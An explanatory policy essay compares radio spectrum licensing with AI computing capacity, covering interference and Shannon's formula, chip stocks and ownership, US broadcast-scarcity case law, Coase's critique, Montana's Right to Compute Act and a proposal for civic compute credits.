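# Radio spectrum and computing capacity: how far the lessons of allocating one apply to the other

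## Radio spectrum and computing capacity: what each is, who owns it and what makes it scarce

Radio spectrum is the range of radio frequencies that people use to send signals through the air for broadcasting, mobile telephones, radar, satellite links and Wi-Fi. Governments have controlled access to it for about a century by dividing the range into bands, deciding what each band is for and licensing particular users to transmit there. Computing capacity for artificial intelligence, or compute, has become a public policy concern more recently. It means both the chips in working data centres that train and run AI systems and the hours of work those chips deliver. Private companies own most of it and, export controls aside, can generally buy it and switch it on without a licence.

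Some writers now want governments to treat compute more like spectrum, by reserving a share for public use, licensing the largest users, capping the total or auctioning it. Their arguments usually start from scarcity. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta owns one of the largest fleets of AI chips, wrote in a manifesto that there will "always be a finite amount of compute". The law professor Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, took this as an acknowledgement that compute is a bottleneck. But a resource can be finite because nobody can make more of it, or because the stock is limited at any one moment. Spectrum seems to be scarce in the first sense and compute, limited by the number of chips that exist today, in the second, though both descriptions need some correction.

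### Frequencies, interference and licences

A radio wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats each second, measured in hertz. A wave at one megahertz (MHz) completes a million cycles a second, and a wave at one gigahertz (GHz) completes a billion. A frequency band is a continuous range of frequencies, and its bandwidth is the difference between its highest and lowest frequencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Frequency and wavelength bands* divides the radio spectrum, up to 3,000 GHz, into nine broad bands. Mobile operators compete for far narrower bands.

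Radio frequencies also differ from one another. Signals at lower frequencies travel further and pass through walls more easily, while higher frequencies have room for wider channels, which carry more data per second. An operator that loses a low band therefore cannot replace it with a high band of equal width. *The Invisible Infrastructure*, a brief on American spectrum policy from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, discusses this trade-off throughout.

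Radio waves pass through one another undamaged. Interference is damage to reception, and it happens inside the receiver. An antenna responds to every wave that reaches it, and together the waves produce a single small electric current. The tuner keeps the part of that current that oscillates near the wanted frequency and suppresses the rest. If a second transmitter nearby uses the same frequency, the tuner lets both signals through, and the receiver may be unable to recover the message. Engineers prevent this mainly by keeping users apart in frequency, place or time. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the scarcity of spectrum to this conflict between users who want the same frequency in the same place at the same time.

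A spectrum licence is permission to transmit on given frequencies in a given area and period, usually with protection from interference. The U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* provides for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", and adds that a licence creates no right beyond its own terms and period. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees spectrum use by companies, states and other non-federal users, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) oversees use by federal agencies, of which the Department of Defense is the largest user. The two agencies have already allocated nearly all usable spectrum, according to GAO. "New" spectrum for mobile networks therefore usually means frequencies that the government has moved other users off or required them to share. Wi-Fi uses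 bands in which the FCC lets anyone transmit without an individual licence, provided the equipment meets technical rules.

When several applicants want the same licence, the regulator has to choose between them. In a comparative selection, or "beauty contest", officials pick the applicant they judge best against published criteria. In a lottery, they draw the winner at random from the qualified applicants. In an auction, they sell the licence to the highest bidder. *Spectrum Policy in the Age of Broadband*, by the Congressional Research Service, describes how the United States has tried all three. Congress authorised lotteries in 1981 but found that some winners only wanted to resell the licence, not run a service. It turned to auctions in 1993, and by 2023 the FCC had held 100 of them and raised over $230 billion. The agency's authority to hold auctions then lapsed for more than two years.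 The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026) reports that this authority was renewed in July 2025, through September 2034, and that the FCC was told to auction another 800 MHz.

### Chips, data centres and the work they do

Compute is manufactured, and its basic component is the AI chip, a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The first chips used this way were graphics processors (GPUs), designed for drawing images. The largest AI systems need thousands of chips, which companies wire together into a cluster and house in a data centre with electricity and cooling. The usual unit for counting the arithmetic is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers.

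The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the cluster builds an AI model by processing a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its performance. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A large training run generally needs many chips close together, because long connections slow the traffic between them, while inference can use many separate copies of the model.

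*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes compute as an instrument of AI policy because it is comparatively easy to find, count and withhold. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and a copy leaves the original as useful as before. Chips are physical objects. Large installations are hard to hide, their capacity is measurable, owners can exclude others from using them, and a handful of firms dominate the critical steps in making chips. Governments license radio transmitters for a different reason, which is that unregulated use can make a frequency useless to everybody, and chips do not interfere with one another in this way.

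Because a new chip may do the work of several old ones, *AI Chip Owners*, by the research institute Epoch AI, counts chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is convenient but rough, because a chip's usefulness for a particular job also depends on factors such as memory and networking, which may matter more than peak arithmetic.

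Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The stock had roughly tripled within that year. Growth has since been somewhat slower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026 estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with a roughly sixfold rise in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

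Part of the increase comes from better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, Broadcom raised its shipments of Google's TPU chips by about 65%, to some 800,000, while the computing power of those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents. A legal limit on the number of chips would have missed a good share of that growth, and a limit on floor space would have missed more.

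Ownership has become more concentrated as computing capacity has expanded. By Epoch AI's count, five hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centre fleets, here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

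Owners and users are often different companies, though. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware on which they train and run their models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest served other customers and purposes, including the systems that choose advertisements and recommend posts. The estimates come from company accounts and analysts' reports, and joint ventures make it harder to say who owns what. Even so, errors of a few percentage points would not change the conclusion that the main owners are a few very large private companies.

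Electricity also limits computing capacity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips because of cooling and other equipment, so sixteen million H100s would need about 22 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so this calculation gives only an order of magnitude, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate in *AI data centers* that AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the consumption of New York state.

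### The two resources compared

| | Radio spectrum | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A fixed range of frequencies, up to 3,000 GHz in American rules; regulators have allocated nearly all of the usable part | About 20 million H100-equivalents in sales by the end of 2025; capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year on a later estimate |
| Owner | The state controls the channels, and licensees hold rights of use for limited periods | Mostly private companies; five hyperscalers held 71% at the end of 2025 |
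| Rivalry | Users of the same frequency, place and time can ruin reception for each other | A job occupies a chip and other jobs wait; chips elsewhere work as before |
| Place | Usable only where the signal reaches | Usable over a network from far away, including from abroad |
| Storability | None: an unused hour is gone | None: an unused hour is gone |
| Wear | None | A chip probably lasts 3 to 6 years |
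| Interchangeability | Limited: range, penetration of walls and channel width vary with frequency | Partial: one TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s, but the exchange rate varies with the job |

Both resources are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use makes them unavailable to others, but the harm to others takes different forms. An unlicensed radio transmitter can ruin a neighbour's reception without anyone touching the neighbour's equipment. Buying ten thousand chips does not make existing chips any less useful. It may raise the price of further chips or of electricity, but that is how ordinary goods become scarce, and it is no special reason to require a licence. The early case for licensing radio, on which American courts later built a legal doctrine, therefore has no direct counterpart in computing.

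Spectrum does not wear out, so whoever receives a right to particular frequencies still has the same frequencies twenty years later. A right to particular chips would be nearly worthless long before then, since Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. A right to a stated quantity of computing power would shrink every year as a share of the total, because chip sales have grown so fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never failed.

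The two resources also differ in how closely they are tied to a place. A spectrum licence for Chicago is of no use in Mumbai, but a company in Mumbai can rent chips in Chicago. This makes national limits on compute easier to escape, which is why governments have begun to regulate remote access.

### How fixed is the spectrum?

"Fixed" is the entry in the table that needs the most qualification. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much information a channel can carry. For a channel with random background noise the formula is

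C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B the bandwidth in hertz, S the signal power at the receiver and N the noise power. If a channel is 20 MHz wide and the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, then 1 + S/N is 16, the logarithm of 16 to base 2 is 4, and the channel can carry at most 20 million × 4 = 80 million bits per second (80 Mbit/s). Better coding can bring a system closer to that limit but cannot reliably exceed it.

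The formula also shows why operators value bandwidth so highly. Doubling the bandwidth at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles the capacity. Doubling capacity through power alone would mean raising the logarithm from 4 to 8, and therefore the signal-to-noise ratio from 15 to 255, which takes seventeen times the power. The stronger signal would also interfere with more receivers further away.

Interference counts as additional noise in the formula if the receiver cannot separate the unwanted signal from the wanted one. Suppose a neighbour's transmission arrives in the same channel four times as strong as the background noise. The ratio falls from 15/1 to 15/5, or 3. The logarithm of 1 + 3 is 2, so capacity halves to 40 Mbit/s.

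Shannon's formula applies to one channel in one place and does not limit how many places can use the same 20 MHz. Mobile telephony depends on this reuse. If an operator serves a town from a single tall mast, everyone in town shares 80 Mbit/s. Suppose the operator replaces the mast with 16 low-powered ones, each covering a small area, or cell. It splits the band into four blocks of 5 MHz and gives adjoining cells different blocks, so that cells with the same block are some distance apart. If the signal is still 15 times as strong as the noise and any leftover interference combined, each cell carries 5 million × 4 = 20 Mbit/s, and the 16 cells together carry 320 Mbit/s.

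If the operator then halves the radius of the cells, it needs 64 of them, and the total rises to 1,280 Mbit/s, sixteen times what the single mast could deliver over the same frequencies. This calculation assumes that customers are spread evenly over the town, which is never the case in practice. Later networks go further and use the whole band in every cell, which causes more interference near the cell edges.

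The capacity of a radio network is partly a manufactured good too, since it depends on masts, sites, cables and electricity, all of which cost money. A higher licence price cannot create more frequencies, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out, but it can make it worthwhile to build more cells that use the existing ones.

Martin Cooper, the engineer who led Motorola's development of the handheld cellular telephone, estimated that the number of conversations, or equivalent transmissions of data, that people can conduct at once in a given area over all the useful spectrum has doubled about every 30 months since Guglielmo Marconi's first experiments in 1895. This is known as Cooper's law. Cooper put the improvement since 1950 at about a millionfold. He attributed a factor of about 25 to using more of the spectrum, another 25 to narrower channels and better ways of encoding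 signals, and 1,600 to reusing the same frequencies in smaller and smaller areas.

These are round numbers from an interested party, since Cooper later founded a company that sold advanced antennas, and there is no physical reason for the rate to continue. But even if each factor is off by half, reuse contributed far more than new frequencies did. Doubling every 30 months means growing by about 32% a year, whereas new AI capacity has lately grown by about 150% a year.

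Even the factor of 25 is evidence against taking "fixed" strictly. The Congressional Research Service (2005) called spectrum finite because the technology of the day could operate only on certain frequencies, which is a limit of the equipment. As engineers built radios for higher frequencies, the usable part of the spectrum grew, although the full range of frequencies stayed the same.

Some scholars went further and suggested that if equipment and rules determine how much traffic the frequencies can carry, exclusive licences may cause much of the scarcity they are supposed to manage. The economist Eli Noam, in *Spectrum Auctions* (1998), predicted that auctions would one day look as outdated as the methods they had replaced. In Noam's scheme, which is closer to renting chips by the hour than to holding a licence, nobody would control a slice of spectrum. Users would pay for access as they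 went by attaching electronic tokens to their transmissions, at prices that rose and fell with congestion.

Kevin Werbach (2002), in *Open Spectrum*, argued that digital equipment had become good enough at telling signals apart for users to share the airwaves without exclusive rights. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, in *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum*, pointed to the existing capacity of the many Wi-Fi access points in homes and offices that serve only their owners. He argued that if nearly all of them were open to any passing device, wireless capacity would increase dramatically with almost no new technology and little new regulation.

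The critics are right about a good deal. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which favours auctions for exclusive licences, distinguishes technical scarcity, which comes from bandwidth, receivers and network design, from legal scarcity, which comes from band plans and licensing rules. It accepts that some interference results from poor receivers and inadequate filters and has little to do with crowding. In 2020, for example, the US FCC set aside the frequencies between 3.98 and 4.0 GHz as an empty buffer so that mobile networks would not disturb the altimeters of commercial aircraft. This 20 MHz buffer is as wide as the channel in the example above. Altimeters with better filters might have needed a smaller one.

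The step from "equipment matters" to "licences are unnecessary" is doubtful. Unlicensed sharing has worked best over short distances, in houses and offices, where weak signals fade before they reach many neighbours, as they do in small cells. A network that must cover the countryside, or a radar that must work without interruption, cannot keep its signals so local. The critics themselves conceded some of this. Werbach (2014), in *Supercommons*, accepted that real-world scarcity remains but defended open access as the best default rule. Noam, in the later *The Economists' Contribution to Radio Spectrum Access*, also expected free unlicensed access to run into practical obstacles, and kept to his forecast of user fees. In 2025 Congress ordered the auction of another 800 MHz. The defensible version of the critique is therefore the modest claim that the rules influence how much traffic a fixed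 range of frequencies carries.

The supply of compute, by contrast, is less flexible in the short run than its rapid long-run growth suggests. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain for AI chips as highly inelastic, meaning that production responds slowly to higher prices. This is because a few firms control steps such as chip fabrication and the most advanced lithography, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A customer who offers double the price may get chips sooner, but mostly by taking them from other customers. Compute can therefore behave much like a fixed stock over a few months, but not over several years, so a rule that divides up today's capacity would in effect deal with a different resource from a rule meant to last a decade.

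### The unused hour

Like hotel rooms, and unlike oil or uranium, radio spectrum and computing capacity cannot be stored for later use. Comparisons of the two usually focus on their differences, and this similarity is easy to overlook. Leaving a frequency idle between three and four in the morning does not provide an extra hour for the evening rush. "Every millisecond not used is capacity wasted", an advocate of shared spectrum said in a talk reported by InternetNews' *Spectrum Perspective*. Idle time on a chip is lost too. Its owner can store the results of past work, above all a trained model, and can often postpone a job until the night, but cannot use yesterday's idle hours tomorrow.

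However, idleness affects spectrum holders and chip owners differently. An H100 chip costs about $25,000, based on Epoch AI's sales data. If it works for four years, or about 35,000 hours, each idle hour wastes about 70 cents of the purchase price, not counting the cost of the building. World capacity is also growing 2.6-fold a year, so a company that held a tenth of it and bought nothing more would hold less than 4% a year later.

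Frequencies do not age as chips do, although a spectrum licence does have an expiry date. Nobody can manufacture more of them, and a holder who leaves them unused may see the licence gain value while keeping a competitor off the air. Congress introduced auctions in 1993 partly to stop speculators from "warehousing" licences, and the FCC's licence conditions require winners to build a network. Hoarding chips can still be worthwhile if it deprives a rival of them for a few critical months, but the hoarder has to keep buying new ones as the old ones age.

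## Broadcast licences and the legal argument from scarcity

American broadcasters do not own the frequencies they use. Since the Radio Act of 1927 they have held licences for limited periods, and for several decades the federal government could impose duties on them that it could not impose on a newspaper, such as giving free airtime to people they had attacked. Judges justified the difference mainly by the scarcity of frequencies. Data centres, by contrast, belong to private companies that bought the land, the buildings and the chips. A shortage of chips might support similar duties for these companies if scarcity alone justified the broadcasters' duties, but the argument is much harder to apply to them if the justification also depended on public control of the frequencies.

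### How a shortage of frequencies became a public duty

Before 1927 a broadcaster needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, but an appeals court ruled in 1923 that the secretary had almost no power to refuse one. In 1926 another court ruled that the secretary, then Herbert Hoover, could not keep a station to its assigned frequency or hours either, and Hoover stopped trying. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the months before Congress acted, and many broadcasters moved to whatever frequency they liked and raised their power.

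The Radio Act of 1927 set up a Federal Radio Commission and required it to grant licences only where this served the public interest. Applicants had to waive any claim to a frequency against the government's power to regulate it. A station that let one candidate for office broadcast had to offer rival candidates the same opportunity, although the Act forbade the commission to censor programmes. The Communications Act of 1934 kept nearly all of these provisions, including the rule that a licence conveys the use of a channel and not its ownership, and transferred the commission's work to the FCC.

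The Supreme Court built a constitutional argument on these provisions in NBC v. United States (1943). The FCC had announced that it would refuse licences to stations whose contracts tied them too closely to a national network, for example by forbidding them to take programmes from anyone else. Stations affiliated with the networks accounted for more than 97% of the country's night-time broadcasting power. NBC objected that the FCC's job was to prevent interference, and that refusing a licence because of a contract violated freedom of speech. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, rejected both points. He argued that Congress had made the commission responsible for deciding who used the airwaves as well as for preventing interference, and that radio, unlike other ways of speaking, "inherently is not available to all". Since some applicants had to be refused, he saw no violation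 of free speech in choosing among them on public-interest grounds. But the case concerned business contracts, and it remained doubtful whether the FCC could also require a station to broadcast something.

That was the issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast a talk in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Hargis claimed that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges. Cook asked the station for free time to reply, and it refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time under the fairness doctrine, its policy that broadcasters must cover public issues and present opposing views.

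All seven justices who took part sided with the FCC. Justice Byron White's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Two stations on the same frequency in the same place drown each other out, so more people want to broadcast than can.
2. The government therefore has to license some applicants and forbid everybody else to transmit.
3. Nobody has a constitutional right to a licence, so the people whom the government turns away have no complaint under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.
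4. The successful applicant has no better constitutional claim to the frequency than the people who went without, and holds it partly on their behalf.
5. The government may therefore require the licensee to let others be heard on it.

White added that Congress could have gone much further than a right of reply and divided each frequency among everyone who wanted it, by hours of the day or days of the week. The broadcasters argued that better technology had ended the scarcity, and the Court answered that new uses for the spectrum had kept pace with the improvements. White also pointed out that established stations owed much of their advantage to the government's decision to license them.

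Later decisions applied the scarcity doctrine unevenly. In CBS v. DNC (1973) the U.S. Supreme Court held that broadcasters did not have to accept paid advertisements on public issues, even though it took the public's right to be informed as the basic criterion for the use of frequencies. In FCC v. NCCB (1978) the Court cited the scarcity of broadcast spectrum in upholding rules against owning a newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same community. The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987, having concluded that it discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects, but the Red Lion decision upholding it remained a precedent.

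White's argument depends as much on the legal ban on unlicensed broadcasting as on the shortage of frequencies. The government does not bar competitors when a company opens a data centre in Ohio, so the company does not hold its chips on anybody else's behalf in White's sense. In a footnote, White set aside the separate claim that stations might be scarce because a market can support only so many of them. A shortage of chips is closer to that economic scarcity than to interference.

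There is a partial exception when a government leases public land for a data centre, pays part of the cost or decides which project gets the last available grid connection in a region, because it is giving one project something that others then cannot have. The broadcasting precedent supports conditions on such benefits better than it supports a duty on all data centres. These conditions can usually be defended as the terms of a bargain even without the precedent.

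### Coase's objection and the replies to it

The economist Ronald Coase objected in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that almost every resource is scarce, in the sense that people want more of it than there is. Land, labour and capital are all scarce, but the United States normally lets people buy and sell them instead of appointing a commission to hand them out. Scarcity explains why some mechanism has to choose among the claimants, but not why that mechanism should be a panel of officials.

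On this view, the chaos of 1926 arose because nobody had a legal right to any frequency. Coase asked the reader to imagine land under the same rules. One person plants a crop, another builds a house on top of it, and a third tears the house down to make a car park. The result would also be chaos, and the remedy would be to establish who owns the plot.

Coase also argued that interference is a conflict between two uses, either of which could give way, and that the law should aim for the most valuable combination of uses rather than the least interference. Suppose transmitting at full power would earn station A an extra $50,000 a year but cost its neighbour B $80,000 in lost audience. If B has the right to clear reception, A will not pay enough to buy it and stays at low power. If A has the right to full power, B can pay A, say, $65,000 to stay at low power, which leaves both better off. If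 B's loss were only $30,000, A would transmit at full power whoever held the right, after paying B if necessary. The initial right therefore determines who pays whom, but not how the frequencies are used.

This result depends on bargaining being easy, and the 1959 article was less clear about that than economists later became. Two stations can strike a deal, but thousands of listeners with spoiled reception cannot easily do so, and Coase conceded that general regulation becomes more attractive when many people are involved. Radio rights are also difficult to define because a signal has no fixed boundary. An AM signal travels much further at night than by day, so the two sides may not even agree on where the damage begins.

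Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, defended the article on this point. They valued it for comparing bargaining and regulation on equal terms, since both have costs and neither should be judged in an idealised form. There is also some historical support for Coase. In 1926 an Illinois court protected the Chicago Tribune's station against a newcomer on a nearby frequency because the Tribune's station had been there first. Judges had started to create something like property in frequencies when Congress intervened.

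The historians Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, raised an objection that better bargaining could not answer. In their account, the legislators of the 1920s acted out of fear that a few companies would control a medium with enormous influence over public opinion, and not simply out of confusion about economics. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas warned in 1926 that American politics would be "largely at the mercy of those who operate these stations". Selling frequencies to the highest bidder would not have calmed that fear and might well have confirmed it. Coase judged allocations by the value of production, which leaves out the harm that concentrated political power can do.

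This reply also applies best to computing. A handful of companies own most AI compute, and someone can worry about their influence without believing that chips resemble radio waves. Because that worry is about concentration, the claim that compute is finite adds little to it. The worry calls for evidence of concentrated power and for suitable remedies, such as merger control.

Coase had already compared the FCC to an imaginary federal commission that chose who could publish newspapers in every American town, and some judges later shared his unease. In 1986 Robert Bork, then an appeals court judge, wrote that scarcity "is a universal fact" and could hardly explain why the law regulated one medium and not another. He pointed out that newspapers also need scarce goods, including newsprint, ink, delivery trucks and computers. His court still followed Red Lion, which was binding precedent.

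After Coase, the doctrine still rests on government favour. The state gave broadcasters exclusive rights, then free of charge, and it is not absurd to ask for something in return. That argument would be much weaker if broadcasters had bought their frequencies outright, as Coase proposed in an idea that later led to spectrum auctions. It barely applies to companies that bought their chips from Nvidia at the market price.

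### Newspapers, cable and the internet

Five years after Red Lion, the Supreme Court heard almost the same dispute about a newspaper. Pat Tornillo was running for the Florida legislature in 1972 when the Miami Herald published editorials against him. A 1913 Florida statute entitled candidates to a free reply of equal prominence, but the Herald refused to print one. The statute's defenders argued that mergers and high start-up costs had left most cities with a single newspaper, so the right to start a competing one meant little in practice.

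In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), Chief Justice Warren Burger set out this argument at length and with some sympathy, but the Court unanimously struck down the statute. It reasoned that printing a compulsory reply takes money and space, so an editor might avoid controversy to escape the requirement. Even if a reply cost nothing, the Court held, the choice of what to print belongs to the editor. The opinion does not mention Red Lion.

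Printing plants in 1974 were in much the same position as AI data centres are now. They were expensive and few companies owned them, but no law stopped others from building them. Tornillo is therefore the obvious precedent against a rule that, in return for their control of computing capacity, AI companies must make their models present certain views or give space to people criticised in the models' output. It is less certain that the companies could persuade a court that a model's output is their speech, as an editorial is a newspaper's, which they would need to do to rely on the case.

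In 1992 Congress required larger cable systems to set aside up to a third of their channels for local broadcast stations. The government defended the rule by citing the broadcasting precedents, but in Turner Broadcasting v. FCC (1994) the Court refused to extend them to cable, because cable channels do not interfere with each other and engineers were about to multiply the number a cable could carry. The Court also refused to treat market failure as a substitute for physical scarcity.

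The Court still upheld the duty to carry local stations, by five votes to four in 1997, after the parties had gathered much more evidence. Because the duty did not depend on what those stations broadcast, the Court applied an intermediate standard, which required the government to prove a real problem and show that its remedy did not burden speech much more than necessary. The problem was a bottleneck, because the company that owned the cable into a house controlled most of what the household could watch.

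Turner is probably the best precedent for a government that wants cloud companies to serve AI developers they would rather turn away. The government would have to prove that these companies control a bottleneck, which might be difficult. A household in 1992 usually had only one cable company to choose from, whereas a developer whom Amazon refuses can try Google, Microsoft, Oracle, a smaller provider or a data centre abroad. The market is concentrated, but a court would want evidence that the largest companies shut people out.

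The third refusal came in Reno v. ACLU (1997), which concerned a federal law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the internet could hardly count as a "scarce" medium, since it offered almost unlimited communication at low cost. Its servers and cables had finite capacity, and private companies had built a large part of them, but Stevens was concerned with whether ordinary speakers could use the internet.

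By that standard, the answer for compute depends on the task. Anybody with a credit card can rent a chip for an hour to run a model, but very few organisations can afford to train one of the largest. A lawyer might therefore argue that Reno covers the users of AI but still allows the law to impose duties on its builders. However, hardly anybody could afford a metropolitan newspaper in 1974 either, and the Supreme Court still ruled against Tornillo.

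### Rules that need no scarcity

These cases relied heavily on scarcity because the rules had to survive First Amendment challenges. Most rules for data centres do not affect speech. Since the 1930s, American courts have upheld ordinary economic regulation as long as the legislature could have had a rational reason for it, which is a very easy test to pass. A law restricting exclusive contracts between car makers and their dealers, for example, would not have needed an argument from scarcity.

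Current legislation on data centres is nearly all of this kind. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that their sponsor ranked among the country's strongest protections for electricity customers and the environment against data centre costs (KPBS, *State senator says new data center laws will protect consumers*, 2026). The same month the US House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centres pay for power grid upgrades (Hale, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*, 2026). Representative Debbie Dingell introduced a bill in December that would create a federal permit for data centres and tie it partly to whether developers cover the electricity, water and infrastructure costs of their projects (Edwards, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*, 2026).

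The justification in each case is that a data centre imposes burdens on other people, which would be just as good a reason if chips were plentiful. This justification has also become more popular. Bernard, who tracks data centre bills for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) that about 11% of the bills for the 2026 sessions created or increased incentives for data centres, down from 32% in an earlier set covering several years.

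The line between the two kinds of rule is not always clear. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper. The state could tax newspapers like any other business, but this tax applied only to the press and exempted each publisher's first $100,000 of supplies a year, so a few large newspapers paid most of it. If a special tax applied only to the chips of a few AI developers, they could argue that it resembles the tax on ink. They might not win, because the same chips also rank advertisements and run scientific simulations, but a general tax on electricity or large buildings would avoid the argument.

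### The right to compute

Montana has made even ordinary regulation of computing harder to defend. The state's Right to Compute Act, the first of its kind, was signed on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Radio Act let broadcasters use a channel without owning it, whereas the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) starts from "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools", which the legislature found in the state constitution's protections of property and free expression.

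Montana law requires government actions that restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The trade group NetChoice called this strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, when it testified for a similar bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). Courts normally apply that test to such things as censorship and racial classifications, rather than to restrictions on a category of equipment.

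The definitions are wide. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, sensors, networks and any other system that helps to process information. Government actions include local ordinances, permits and administrative practices. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" that no less restrictive measure can achieve, and the Act lists four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
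- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending common law nuisances from data centres, which would normally cover things like excessive noise

The list is not exhaustive, and it is unclear whether higher electricity bills or heavy water use would qualify. The operative sentence is also ambiguous. It covers government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A company will read those words as a description of every restriction, but a city can read them as a condition, so that the strict test applies only after somebody has shown that a rule infringes one of those rights. The legislature's statement of intent refers to "any restrictions", which favours the company's reading.

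Barkley and Chinault's *Right to Compute Explained*, which surveys the 2026 sessions, lists no other state as an adopter. It lists bills in Ohio and South Carolina as introduced. New Hampshire's House killed a proposed constitutional amendment, and the ordinary bill that followed went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The idea still has organised backing from ALEC, an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, whose model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, contains the same test in almost the same words.

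Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argue for such laws. They say that people should be free to use lawful tools without asking permission, that the government should have to justify any exception, and that the law should punish harmful conduct rather than restrict computing capacity. They concede that property rights and the Constitution may already imply these principles, but think they are worth writing into law when legislators begin to regulate by computing power. Their main example of the danger is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They imagine a family that needs special approval for a powerful home server. As they acknowledge, the bill would have applied only to developers of extremely expensive models, so the family example depends on later legislators lowering the threshold.

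Their preference for rules about conduct is reasonable where the harm is visible and somebody can be held responsible afterwards. The case for it is weaker for dangers that a government would want to prevent, and for those the amount of computing power is one of the few things officials can measure beforehand. The Montana legislature acknowledged in the Act's preamble that technology industry leaders had expressed concern about high risks to public health and safety from some uses of powerful computing. The bill at first required a means of shutting down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The final Act requires only a risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the system.

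Critics have mostly raised more local concerns. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* noted that the bills would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI as large companies raced to build data centres. Soon afterwards in Montana, for example, a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require a two-thirds county vote on any such project. The county commissioners did not know whether they could regulate the project at all. "We don't know what we have the power to do," their chair said (Vanderby 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). Such uncertainty can stop a small county from acting even where a court would have upheld its rule.

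A lawsuit in Missoula may settle part of the question. In October 2026 the city council broadened its definition of data centres to close what city staff called a loophole. The change kept data centres from expanding within the city limits (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). CubCloud AI, founded in Missoula, sued on 4 November. Its lawyers, from the libertarian Goldwater Institute, argue that the city has no compelling interest and that a blanket restriction is not narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*).

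Under ordinary zoning law the city would probably win, because American courts have let cities separate industry from housing since 1926. Under the Act, the city has to explain why a decibel limit would not have been enough, and if the strict test applies, the company seems to have the stronger argument on that point. A Montana scheme to license large clusters of chips or reserve part of their time for public use would face the same test, but a federal scheme would not, because the Act does not override federal law.

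## A proposal that data centre builders set aside computing time for public use

Goodman's article on Zuckerberg's manifesto also proposes a way to deal with scarce compute. Hyperscalers that build data centres would have to reserve some capacity as "civic compute credits", which nonprofits, local governments and educational institutions could use as they saw fit. Goodman compares the credits to a public park and cites two American precedents. The FCC reserved broadcast channels for noncommercial stations, and cable companies had to set aside channels for public, educational and governmental use (PEG channels).

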